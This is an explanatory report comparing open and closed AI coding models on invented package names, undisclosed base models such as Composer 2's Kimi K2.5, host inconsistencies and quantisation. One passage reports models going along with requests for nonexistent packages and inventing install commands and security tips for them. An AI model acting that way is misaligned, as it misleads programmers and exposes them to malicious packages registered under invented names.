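Refusals lower only the rate per generation, because they count toward the total number of responses but name no packages. Churilov counts a response as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. The last column of the table excludes refusals from the total.

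| Model | Kind | Invented, per mention | Invented, per generation | Refusals | Per generation, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Closed | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

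GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per generation, because it refused almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning level to save money, which may have affected both rates. Per mention, DeepSeek V3.2 invented packages about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, and somewhat more often than the two Claude models. Among responses that contained code, only those from Claude Haiku 4.5 included an invented package less often than DeepSeek's.

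Churilov concludes that the best models of 2026 are about as good as the best closed model of 2024, but this compares their overall rates of inventing packages with GPT-4 Turbo's rate for Python alone. All five new models invented packages slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo in Python (4.4% to 6.0%) and less often in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%). DeepSeek V3.2's rates were 5.5% in Python and 2.9% in JavaScript, far below those of any open model of 2024 in either language.

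The main limitation is that Churilov tested only one open model, so the result shows that an open model can match closed ones, not that open models generally do. Churilov left out small, fine-tuned and quantised models, and expects some of them still invent packages as often as the models of 2024. It is also slightly uncertain which DeepSeek model answered, because DeepSeek's service doesn't let customers fix a version and during the test it returned the identifier of a newer model, V4 Flash. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so any of the five models may have seen them in training, which would make all the rates look too low.

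### How often people register invented names

The five models invented 2,282 different names between them, and people had registered 25 of these, or 1.1%, within about six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to people who registered a name to protect it. In addition, at least 23 names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed.

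If 5% of package mentions are inventions and someone registers 1% of the invented names, about one mention in 2,000 leads to a package that was registered only after a model made up its name. This estimate assumes that attackers choose names at random, but they would probably prefer names that models invent often, which would make the true figure higher. The risk is small for a programmer who installs a few packages a week, but greater for a company whose assistants install thousands.

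All five models invented the same 104 of the names, so one malicious package could reach users of both open and closed models. Churilov sent the list of 104 privately to security staff at PyPI and the security company Socket, and it became public by accident the next day, which made it possible to check whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. Over the following months, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each case. However, with so few published names, the comparison could have detected only a very large effect, roughly a rise from 1% to 10%.

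### Does the gap now follow size?

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) studied the small open models that many programmers run on their own computers. The study gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, running on a hosting provider's servers. A program checked the packages in each answer, and if it found a suspicious one, the model had to try again. In several groups of routine requests, such as data engineering, 0% to 10% of the requests still failed after the second attempt. In the groups most likely to make the model invent packages, 40% to 73% failed. Some of those requests named fictional packages, while others asked for something like the newest and most capable library for a task.

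These percentages differ from ordinary hallucination rates because they count requests rather than packages and leave out mistakes that the model corrected on its second attempt. Of the 300 requests, 114 needed a second attempt, and 86 of those still failed. The figures also include failures caused by packages that exist, because the program flagged any package whose registry entry looked neglected. About half of the 179 flags were for such packages, and 36 were for PIL, the name that correct code uses to import the popular Pillow package. Some of the code counted as failing was therefore probably good.

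The study also cannot show an effect of size or openness. Raj and Sahu did not test any closed model on these requests, and they tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, only on the requests that the smaller one had failed. The larger model failed on 71 of those 85, which suggests that related models share some weaknesses, but a fair comparison of the two would require testing both on all 300 requests.

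Djire and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of model size. They asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. In each family where they tested two sizes, the larger model invented a much smaller share of the packages it recommended.

| Family | Smaller model | Invented | Larger model | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
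| DeepSeek Coder | 1.3B | 39.2% | 6.7B | 20.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 38.2% | 4B | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B | 47.9% | 3B | 27.6% |

Training evidently matters too, since Llama 3.1 8B invented 29.7% of its packages and the smaller Gemma 3 4B only 18.4%. In Python alone, the eight models invented 12% to 36% of their packages, compared with 4% to 6% for the models in Churilov's study. Djire and colleagues asked for lists of packages rather than code, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

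Size helps much less when the programmer's own request contains the mistake. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested 17 open models with between 6.7 and 671 billion weights on impossible requests. Many of these asked for code using a plausible package or feature that doesn't exist, and the right answer was to point this out. Models with up to 7 billion weights wrote code based on the fictional item 88% of the time, and models with at least 80 billion did so 61% of the time. For fictional JavaScript and Rust packages, those rates rose to 100% and 85%. DeepSeek V3.2, which had done well in Churilov's test, went along with all 22 of these requests. For one fictional package, it supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

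The exception was MiniMax M3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It accepted 31% of the fictional packages and features, but on 28 of the study's 361 requests it reached its output limit while still reasoning and never answered.

Dasu and colleagues also gave the models 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled. The smallest models invented something in about 11% of their answers, on average, while both the 14–32 billion group and the largest group did so in under 3%. For ordinary requests, models may gain most of the benefit of size by about 30 billion weights. But the small models were also the oldest, and the researchers ran every model below 80 billion weights in quantised form, so size may not explain all of the difference.

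Model size fits the evidence better than openness does. The open models of 2024 were small, the one that caught up with the closed models is very large, and small open models still lag. Size isn't the whole explanation, since Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer packages than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the larger model in the same family. None of these studies gave the same prompts to small open models and to closed ones released in 2026. Running Churilov's prompts on several sizes of one recent open family, and on the cheapest closed models, would nearly settle the question.

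### What reduces invented packages, and at what cost

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two open models. The first was retrieval, which added the five most relevant entries from a database of popular packages to the prompt. The second was self-checking, in which the model classified each package it had named as real or invented and tried again if it classified any as invented. The third was fine-tuning the models on their own earlier answers with the invented packages removed.

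| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages, no remedy | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| With retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| With self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| With fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| With all three | 2.4% | 9.3% |
| Coding problems solved before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Coding problems solved after fine-tuning | 25.3% | 16.4% |

After fine-tuning, DeepSeek Coder invented packages at a lower rate than any of the GPT models, but it solved only half as many coding problems as before. Self-checking did little to lower the rate for CodeLlama, which tended to classify any package as real.

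A newer method avoids most of this damage. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) check whether the packages named in a model's code exist, then train the model to make the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what it would have written before. They repeat this with reworded prompts so that the model does not just memorise the corrections. The rate of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek Coder model, and its average score on coding tests rose slightly. In a 16-billion-weight model the rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score dropped by about four points. The test of invented packages was narrow, using only 40 rewordings of the 20 training prompts.

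This method retrains the weights, so using an open model may help an integrator reduce this kind of error, even when that model is worse to begin with.

Retrieval requires no training, but the results vary by language. In Djire and colleagues' tests, it cut the average rate of invented packages across all eight models from 29.7% to 18.1%, with the largest improvements in Ruby and Rust. In JavaScript, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Always choosing the most probable next token, instead of allowing some randomness, reduced the overall average to 25.6% without extra computation.

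The simplest defence is to look up each package in the registry before installing it. This requires no change to the model, so an integrator can add it to any assistant, open or closed. In Churilov's study, people had registered only about 1% of the invented names after six months, so a lookup would still have caught nearly all of them. It would have missed the registered ones, which are the only ones that can do harm. Raj and Sahu therefore added a check for signs that a package is genuine, such as named maintainers and a link to its source code. A simple rule based on those two signs worked as well as a trained classifier, but an attacker could fake them, and a new, legitimate package may lack both.

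## How do developer tools use open models, and do they say which ones?

Coding tools use open models in four main ways. A programmer can run a model locally, rent one from a host, send requests through a router that picks a host or a model, or use a tool company's own fine-tune. Programmers who run or rent a model choose it by name. A router may not show which model answered, and the base model of a fine-tune stays unknown unless the company names it or someone else identifies it. Cursor did not name the base model of Composer 2 in its launch post in March 2026, but the base model of Composer 2.5 was public from its release in May.

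### Four ways to use an open model

To run a model locally, a programmer downloads the weights, usually from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. The programmer then starts a program to run them and enters that program's address in the editor's settings. No code leaves the machine, and the programmer pays no per-token fee. The files identify the model and version, and they stay the same until the programmer replaces them. But an ordinary computer can run only small models, which tend to name software packages that don't exist more often than larger models do.

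Larger models need servers, so programmers and tool companies pay hosts such as Fireworks AI to run them. Each request includes the model's name, but the name alone doesn't show whether the host has compressed the weights, which can affect reliability.

A router gives customers access to many models and hosts through one API. OpenRouter uses live measurements of more than 80 hosts to choose one for each request, so two requests for the same open model, sent a few seconds apart, can run on different companies' servers. Hugging Face began sending its own customers' language-model requests through OpenRouter on 16 November 2026, as Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*.

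Some routers choose the model as well, sending easy tasks to cheap models, often open ones, and saving expensive closed models for hard tasks. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, investment research from Sacra, describes this as a standard feature of coding tools such as Cursor. If the tool doesn't show which model it used for each task, a programmer who finds a call to a function that doesn't exist can't tell which model wrote it.

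The fourth way is to fine-tune an open model for a particular product, as Cursor did with Composer 2. Price is one attraction. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that on Artificial Analysis' coding tests, Composer 2.5 in fast mode cost $0.44 per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting in Anthropic's coding tool cost $4.14. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the tests and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.

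### How much do programmers use open models?

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly in the 13 months to November 2025. The researchers worked for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. Open models' share of the tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. Over the year, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens and other open models averaged 13.7%.

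Open models handled a much smaller share of coding tokens than of all tokens. Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November, but it made up only 15–20% of open models' tokens, while role-play made up more than half. If open models handled a third of all tokens, and half of all tokens were for programming, open models handled only about 10–13% of programming tokens. This estimate is rough because the percentages cover slightly different periods. The categories are also approximate, since OpenRouter assigned them by running a classifier on a sample of about 0.25% of requests, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt.

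Open models' overall share rose sharply in 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they processed 56% of tokens in August on Vercel's AI Gateway, another router, their first majority there. The investor Tunguz put their share on OpenRouter at 69.1%, counting only tokens from models he could identify as open or closed. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were open, and seven of those were Chinese.

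Open models have probably gained in coding too, though none of these 2026 figures separates coding from other uses. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Dataconomy that US companies use Chinese open models especially heavily for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Programming is a large part of that work.

Token counts mostly measure what people send to a model. In late 2025 the average request on OpenRouter had more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens. Coding requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens, because the tool sends parts of the project along with the question. A model used on large projects can therefore account for a large share of tokens without writing much code.

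Router data also covers only part of the market. It leaves out programmers who run models locally, so small open models, whose share on OpenRouter was falling, may be growing elsewhere, as Aubakirova and colleagues note. It also leaves out customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. People who want to switch between many models have more reason to use a router than people who always use Claude, so router data probably overstates open models' share of the whole market. Mozilla estimated that open models had about a third of usage but only 4% of revenue.

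Fine-tunes cause an error in the other direction, making the share of open models look too low. Aubakirova and colleagues class a model as open only if its weights are public, so Composer 2 would count as closed, even though Cursor made it from Kimi K2.5. The share of AI-written code that comes from open models or their descendants could be well above or below the routers' figures.

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 programmers who were adding AI features to their own applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of open-model users ran them in production (in a finished product), compared with 63% of closed-model users. Multiplying these percentages gives about 40% of all respondents with an open model in production and 45% with a closed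 one.

The respondents were building AI products, so the survey doesn't show how many programmers use an open model to write code. It does suggest what worries people who build on open models. In Mozilla's breakdown, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge and 17% said the model did not perform well enough. The list of challenges had no separate option for false statements by the model, and people who found open models too unreliable may already have stopped using them.

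Downloads from Hugging Face are another common measure. Chinese models accounted for 41% of them in the company's spring 2026 report, according to 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. But download counts can understate use, since a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, or overstate it, since an automated test may download the same files every night. The counts also cover models of every kind. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that the most downloaded model on the whole site at the time was one that detects sexually explicit images.

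Researchers can also look for models in published code. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for the names of 9,112 popular models. It analysed the Python files it found, to exclude models named only in comments, and identified 6,999 models in use across 136,375 projects. This measure is closer to real use than downloads are, but it counts each project once, however many users it has. It also misses private code, code in other programming languages and most commercial coding assistants.

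### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor's launch post for Composer 2, published on 19 March 2026, presented the model as Cursor's own "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention Kimi K2.5. Within hours, an X user called Fynn found the connection between the two models. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays data between an application and the internet and can show its contents. One of the requests contained the model's identifier.

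Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, then confirmed it: "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!", as quoted in Briefly's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*. He said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it was "a miss" to leave Kimi out of the launch post, according to eWeek.

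Robinson's figure means Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot. This suggests Composer 2 is much more than a renamed Kimi, but it doesn't mean three quarters of the model's factual knowledge came from Cursor. Cursor started from Kimi's weights, so an error Kimi had learned about an obscure library would remain in Composer 2 unless further training corrected it. Reinforcement learning also uses much of its computing power to have the model attempt tasks, which probably teaches it fewer new facts than training on text with the same computing power. The split in computing power matters more in EU law, which uses a compute threshold to decide when a fine-tuner takes on some of a developer's duties.

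The missing name also raised a licensing question. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted a clause Moonshot had added to the otherwise standard MIT licence for Kimi K2.5. The clause requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in their user interface. VentureBeat put Cursor's value at $29.3 billion, so its revenue was probably above the limit.

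In a statement on 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot did not say whether the partnership had waived the display requirement. A copyright owner can offer the same work to different customers on different terms, so the clause may never have applied to Cursor.

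Even when the clause applies, it is a poor way to inform programmers. It exists to make large companies credit Moonshot, and a smaller tool company can sell a fine-tune of Kimi K2.5 without disclosing the model's name.

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May, and this time the base model was publicly known at release. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), published that day, identified it as Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the training method described in its Composer 2 technical report, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks (exercises made by a model). Cursor did not disclose its additional training data or which model wrote the exercises, so programmers can't check whether the new data taught Composer 2.5 anything false.

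Composer's base model may soon change. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* adds that Cursor was training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware, and that SpaceX had obtained the right to buy the company. SpaceX has since bought it and renamed the tool Grok Build, DevOps.com reported in December 2026. A programmer who learned in May that Composer was based on Kimi can't assume that the next version will be too.

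### What gets lost between a base model and a product

Laufer and colleagues built family trees for the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the tags where uploaders name the model they started from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants in a tree covering five generations.

Models derived from other models tend to have less documentation than their parents. About a third of the models on the site had no model card, the page where an uploader describes a model and its limits. When a model and its parent both had a card, the newer one was about half as long on average. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". An integrator that picks a third- or fourth-generation model may find very little about what anyone has tested.

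Licences also differed between a model and its parent in 14.98% of 320,065 such links, and the newer licence was usually looser. This can remove a trace of the model's origin. For instance, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the licence, but fine-tuners often replace it with a general-purpose licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

The trees depend on what uploaders choose to declare. If someone fine-tunes a model and doesn't tag the base, the link is missing. A model that its maker never uploads, such as Composer 2, does not appear at all.

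Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub. They collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then compared the models' licences with those of the projects that used them. Under the researchers' rules, 128,568 of the 362,424 links between models and projects (35.5%) broke the terms of the model's licence. Two existing sets of rules for comparing licences gave very different results.

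| Step | Jewitt and colleagues' rules | European Commission's rules | Rules from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The disagreement is mainly about licences written for AI models, such as those for Llama and Gemma. Jewitt and colleagues read these as requiring an application to include the model's original terms, even if its own code has a different licence. The older rules were written for ordinary software and don't cover these licences. In 84.9% of the violations, a project with a permissive licence used a model with one of these AI licences. If all those cases were lawful, the violation rate would drop from 35.5% to about 5%.

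Some of the licence violations that Jewitt and colleagues counted may not be violations. Many programs download a model's weights from Hugging Face when they run instead of including them, and a lawyer might say that such a program doesn't pass on the model at all. But the count covers only direct contradictions between licences, and Jewitt and colleagues expect that a more cautious legal reading would find more violations. Wrong licence tags on Hugging Face, or licence files that their software failed to recognise, would also affect the results.

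For someone trying to learn where a product came from, the legality matters less than how rarely applications keep the notice. Only 0.4% of the links from models with special AI licences led to applications with the same type of licence. The model's name is still in the project's code, where the researchers found it, but people who use the finished application seldom read its code, and they can't if the product is closed.

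### Testing where a model came from

When a company doesn't name its base model, outsiders can sometimes identify it. Fynn's method is the simplest, but it works only if the model's identifier passes through the user's machine. If Cursor had sent every request to its own servers under the name "Composer 2" and changed the name there, the proxy would not have revealed the base model.

Another clue is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Some of a model's weights correspond to particular tokens and would need retraining if the tokenizer were replaced, so fine-tuners usually keep the original. A tester can send a service unusual text, such as rare Chinese words or long runs of spaces, and compare the billed token count with the count from each known tokenizer. The tool's hidden standing instructions add to the billed count, but the tester can cancel them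 out by sending two different texts and using only the difference between their counts.

If the token counts don't match, the suspected base model is probably wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because one developer's models often share a tokenizer, and a company can use a published tokenizer to train a new model.

A model's answers contain more information about its origin. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, a 2026 study, tested this on known descendants of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. To capture what each model knew, the researchers took 50 prompts from each of six datasets and collected five answers to each prompt, or 1,500 answers per model. A fine-tuned model should keep much of its parent's knowledge, including its mistakes. However, similar answers don't prove descent, because a company can train a new model on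 another model's answers, and the two may then make the same mistakes without sharing any weights.

Access to the weights allows a more direct comparison, because fine-tuning usually changes a base model's weights only slightly, while separately trained models have unrelated weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover a whole family tree. It defines a tree as one pretrained model and its descendants, each made by fine-tuning exactly one parent on a single task. It also assumes that the researchers have every model in the tree.

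Commercial models often don't meet those assumptions. Cursor trained Composer 2 in two stages, so at least one intermediate model existed that outsiders don't have. A merged model, which combines the weights of several others, has more than one parent. A tool company with a closed fine-tune normally won't share its weights, so this kind of test is more useful to an auditor or a court than to a programmer.

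Any of these tests can miss the true base or match an unrelated model, and false matches become a serious problem when a tester tries many candidates. Suppose a test recognises the true base 90% of the time and wrongly matches an unrelated model 2% of the time. If a tester tries 200 possible bases and one of them is right, the test will produce about four false matches on average, so fewer than one match in five will be correct. But if the tester already thinks one particular model is about 50% likely to be the base, perhaps because of a leaked identifier or an unusual tokenizer, a match raises that probability to about 98%.

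Even a correct match shows only that the product's model was derived from a particular base model. It doesn't show what data the company added, whether it had permission to use the base model, or whether the product makes fewer mistakes than the base model.

### What programmers need to know, and why companies don't tell them

Tool companies would help programmers most by publishing how often their finished products invent packages, functions or facts, with the denominator stated. Few programmers could measure this themselves. If a company doesn't publish these figures, the next most useful disclosure is the name of the base model, which lets programmers look up what others have measured. Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, so its users could look up Kimi K2.5's rate in Naser's audit of invented citations. Composer 2's own rate may differ, because fine-tuning can make a model more or less reliable.

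*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) argues that a model's lineage helps predict its performance. One of its experiments used 143 relatives of Qwen 2.5 7B, 18 of them to test the prediction method. But performance on general tests is a poor guide to how often a model states falsehoods, so the base model's record on a test such as AA-Omniscience would be more helpful than its family's general scores.

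The model name has to include the version, because Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 are different models, and a family name such as Qwen covers models from about a billion weights to several hundred billion. A programmer can also usually estimate from the version when the training data ends, and therefore which library releases the model can't have learned about. If a tool switches between models, the programmer needs to know which one wrote each piece of code.

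Knowing the base model also matters when a programmer uses one tool to check another. Two assistants with different names may both be built on Kimi K2.5, and if one recommends a nonexistent package, the other may be more likely to accept it. Raj and Sahu's results for two Llama models suggest that related models share some weaknesses. A second model from a different family is probably a better check, but an imperfect one, because all the models in Churilov's study produced some of the same nonexistent package names.

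Even a tool company that disclosed everything it knew would leave gaps, because it can pass on only what the base model's developer has published and what it has learned from its own tests. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open models in August 2026 and found that none came with the training data details that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

One possible reason companies don't name a base model is its country of origin. TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot* suggested that building on a Chinese model was "particularly fraught" at the time, though Cursor did not give that explanation itself. A company might well fear losing customers who distrust Chinese models, but those customers would also most want to know which model it used.

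Another reason is reputation. VentureBeat read the launch of Composer 2 as an attempt to show that Cursor was a serious AI laboratory, and naming someone else's model would have weakened that message. A company may also worry that the name will mislead customers. If three quarters of the computing power went into its own training, they may hear "Kimi" and judge the product by results that no longer apply. This concern is reasonable, but the company can address it by publishing its own results next to the base model's, as Cursor later did for coding tasks.

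Secrecy might also protect a commercial advantage, since a competitor that learns which base works well can download the same one. In Cursor's case that protection lasted a few hours, and a competitor would still have lacked Cursor's data and training methods, which took most of the computing power. Finally, a company that never names its base can replace it without explaining why. But a new base can change which mistakes the tool makes, and a programmer who doesn't know about the change has no reason to test the tool again.

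## Does an open model stay as reliable once others host, compress or fine-tune it?

An open model does not always stay as reliable when others host, compress or fine-tune it. In November 2025, every tool call from one of Moonshot's Kimi models was valid at some hosts, while at others only 72% were. Compressing a model to 8 bits per weight barely affects how many facts it recalls, but compressing it to 4 bits usually lowers recall by a few percentage points and occasionally by far more. Fine-tuning can increase or reduce hallucination, depending on the training data and on what the training rewards. Open models have an advantage over closed services because a company can keep the exact version it tested and run it again after an error.

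### Why the same weights can give different answers

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test, the host's software first turns the conversation into a single text. It follows a chat template that marks who wrote each part and where the model's answer should begin. If the template is faulty, the model may continue the programmer's message instead of answering it.

Hosts also limit how much text the model can receive at once. If the software cuts off the excess, the model may not receive the manual page it needs and may answer from memory instead. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that these context limits differed between hosts of the same model in late 2025. Some hosts also reported a failed request as a success with an empty answer, so the customer's program could not detect the failure. Li and colleagues work for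 a company that routes requests between hosts, and they did not measure answer quality.

The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling settings determine how the software picks one. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens, and a setting called top-p excludes the least probable ones. Different chips and programs may also add the same numbers in a different order and, because of rounding, get very slightly different totals. This can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally probable.

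To open a file or run a test, the model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the software has to recognise. If the software rejects a correct call, the model doesn't receive the file or the test result.

### How much hosts differ

Most programmers depend on a host to run the largest open models. Kimi K2, for example, needs at least 16 data-centre GPUs, according to Moonshot AI's instructions. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to the company's own API and to other hosts, and reports the share of each host's tool calls that are valid. The table shows some results from 15 November 2025 for two versions of the model.

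| Host | Valid tool calls, K2-0905 | Valid tool calls, K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A host that scores well on one model may score poorly on another. DeepInfra had a perfect score on K2-0905 but one of the lower scores on K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud did badly on K2-0905 and fairly well on K2 Thinking.

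The verifier also checks whether the model calls tools in the same cases as it does on Moonshot's API. If P is the share of the host's tool calls that match one on Moonshot's API, and R is the share of Moonshot's that match one at the host, then

trigger similarity = 2PR / (P + R)

Moonshot's API averaged only 84% similarity when compared with itself on K2-0905 because of randomness, so the company accepts any score above 80%. Groq's calls were all valid, but their similarity to those from Moonshot's API was 69.5%. Nebius scored 50.6% and made only about half as many calls as Moonshot's API.

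An invalid or missing tool call can lead to a false statement, because an assistant that fails to open a file may guess what is in it.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such failure to its causes. vLLM is free software for running models, and an engineer who used it to run K2-0905 got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's API. There were three faults:

- Moonshot's chat template did not openly declare one of its settings, so vLLM ignored the setting as a security precaution. As a result, the text sent to the model lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
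- vLLM converted empty messages into a data structure that the template could not handle, and the template pasted the structure into the conversation as text.
- vLLM discarded some usable tool calls because their labels were not in exactly the expected form.

After Moonshot corrected its template and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM, the same weights produced about 1,000 valid calls. About a quarter of the calls were still invalid, often because the model tried to use a tool unavailable for that request. This is a hallucination by the model itself, but Moonshot's API prevents it with a component that blocks any token naming an unavailable tool. vLLM had no such component at the time. Four hosts had similar rates of valid calls on K2-0905, at 72% or 73%, so they may have lacked it too. If so, part of the gap between Moonshot and those hosts came from software that Moonshot had not released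 with the weights.

In 2026 Moonshot introduced a broader test, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The test checks sampling settings, image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding tasks, and takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot had found that wrong sampling settings explained many of the poor scores users reported for K2 Thinking, and that differences between its own API and outside hosts were widespread.

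### Tests that compare the text itself

Moonshot's verifier works only for Kimi. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for any model whose weights are available. It collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the host, and the same number from a reference copy of the weights. Let S(A, B) be the average share of positions at which an answer from A and an answer from B to the same prompt have the same character. Then

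distance = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)

If answers from the same source match at 12% of positions and answers from different sources match at 8%, the distance is 0.12 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.08. If the host is running the same model in the same way, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance can arise by chance, the researchers repeat the calculation with two sets of answers from the reference weights.

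In summer 2024 they tested four Llama models at nine hosts, for a total of 31 endpoints (one model at one host). Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

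A host's model can fail the test without giving worse answers. On coding problems, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. A changed model can also pass, since in simulations the test typically detected about 77% of changes such as compression or fine-tuning.

In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) sent 12 short prompts 50 times each to DeepSeek's API and to six outside hosts of DeepSeek models. All six hosts differed from DeepSeek's API, while a repeat test of the API showed no difference. The size of the difference had little relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

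Longer tasks may be more sensitive to how a model is hosted. DigitalOcean's output was sometimes unusually different from what the official model would have written. On Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands, DigitalOcean's version passed 82.6% of the quarter of tasks that needed the least model output and 13.6% of the quarter that needed the most. But long tasks are probably harder at any host, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison did not grow steadily with length. The researchers also ran the output test and Terminal-Bench at different times, and they describe the link between the results as exploratory.

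Some sellers may provide a different model from the one they advertise, and this affects closed models too. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 endpoints on eleven unofficial reselling platforms and flagged 12 as inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude models and two as GLM-4.7, an open model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different output from OpenAI's. Customers can avoid this by buying from the developer or an authorised cloud company.

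### What quantisation does to factual recall

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes. At 4 bits, the same model takes up about 7 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, while 8 bits can represent 256.

Suppose a model answering the JavaScript question about super.prop has to choose between "ReferenceError", which is correct, and "TypeError". In this simplified example, each answer's score is the sum of two weights. The 4-bit version rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, and the 8-bit version to the nearest 0.00625.

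| | ReferenceError | TypeError | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.24 + 0.33 = 0.57 | 0.16 + 0.38 = 0.54 | ReferenceError |
| 8-bit | 0.2375 + 0.33125 = 0.56875 | 0.1625 + 0.38125 = 0.54375 | ReferenceError |
| 4-bit | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | TypeError |

If the original scores had been further apart, the model would still have given the right answer, even at 4 bits. Quantisation is therefore most likely to change an answer when the scores were already close. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ improve on simple rounding by trying to limit the errors that most affect the model's output.

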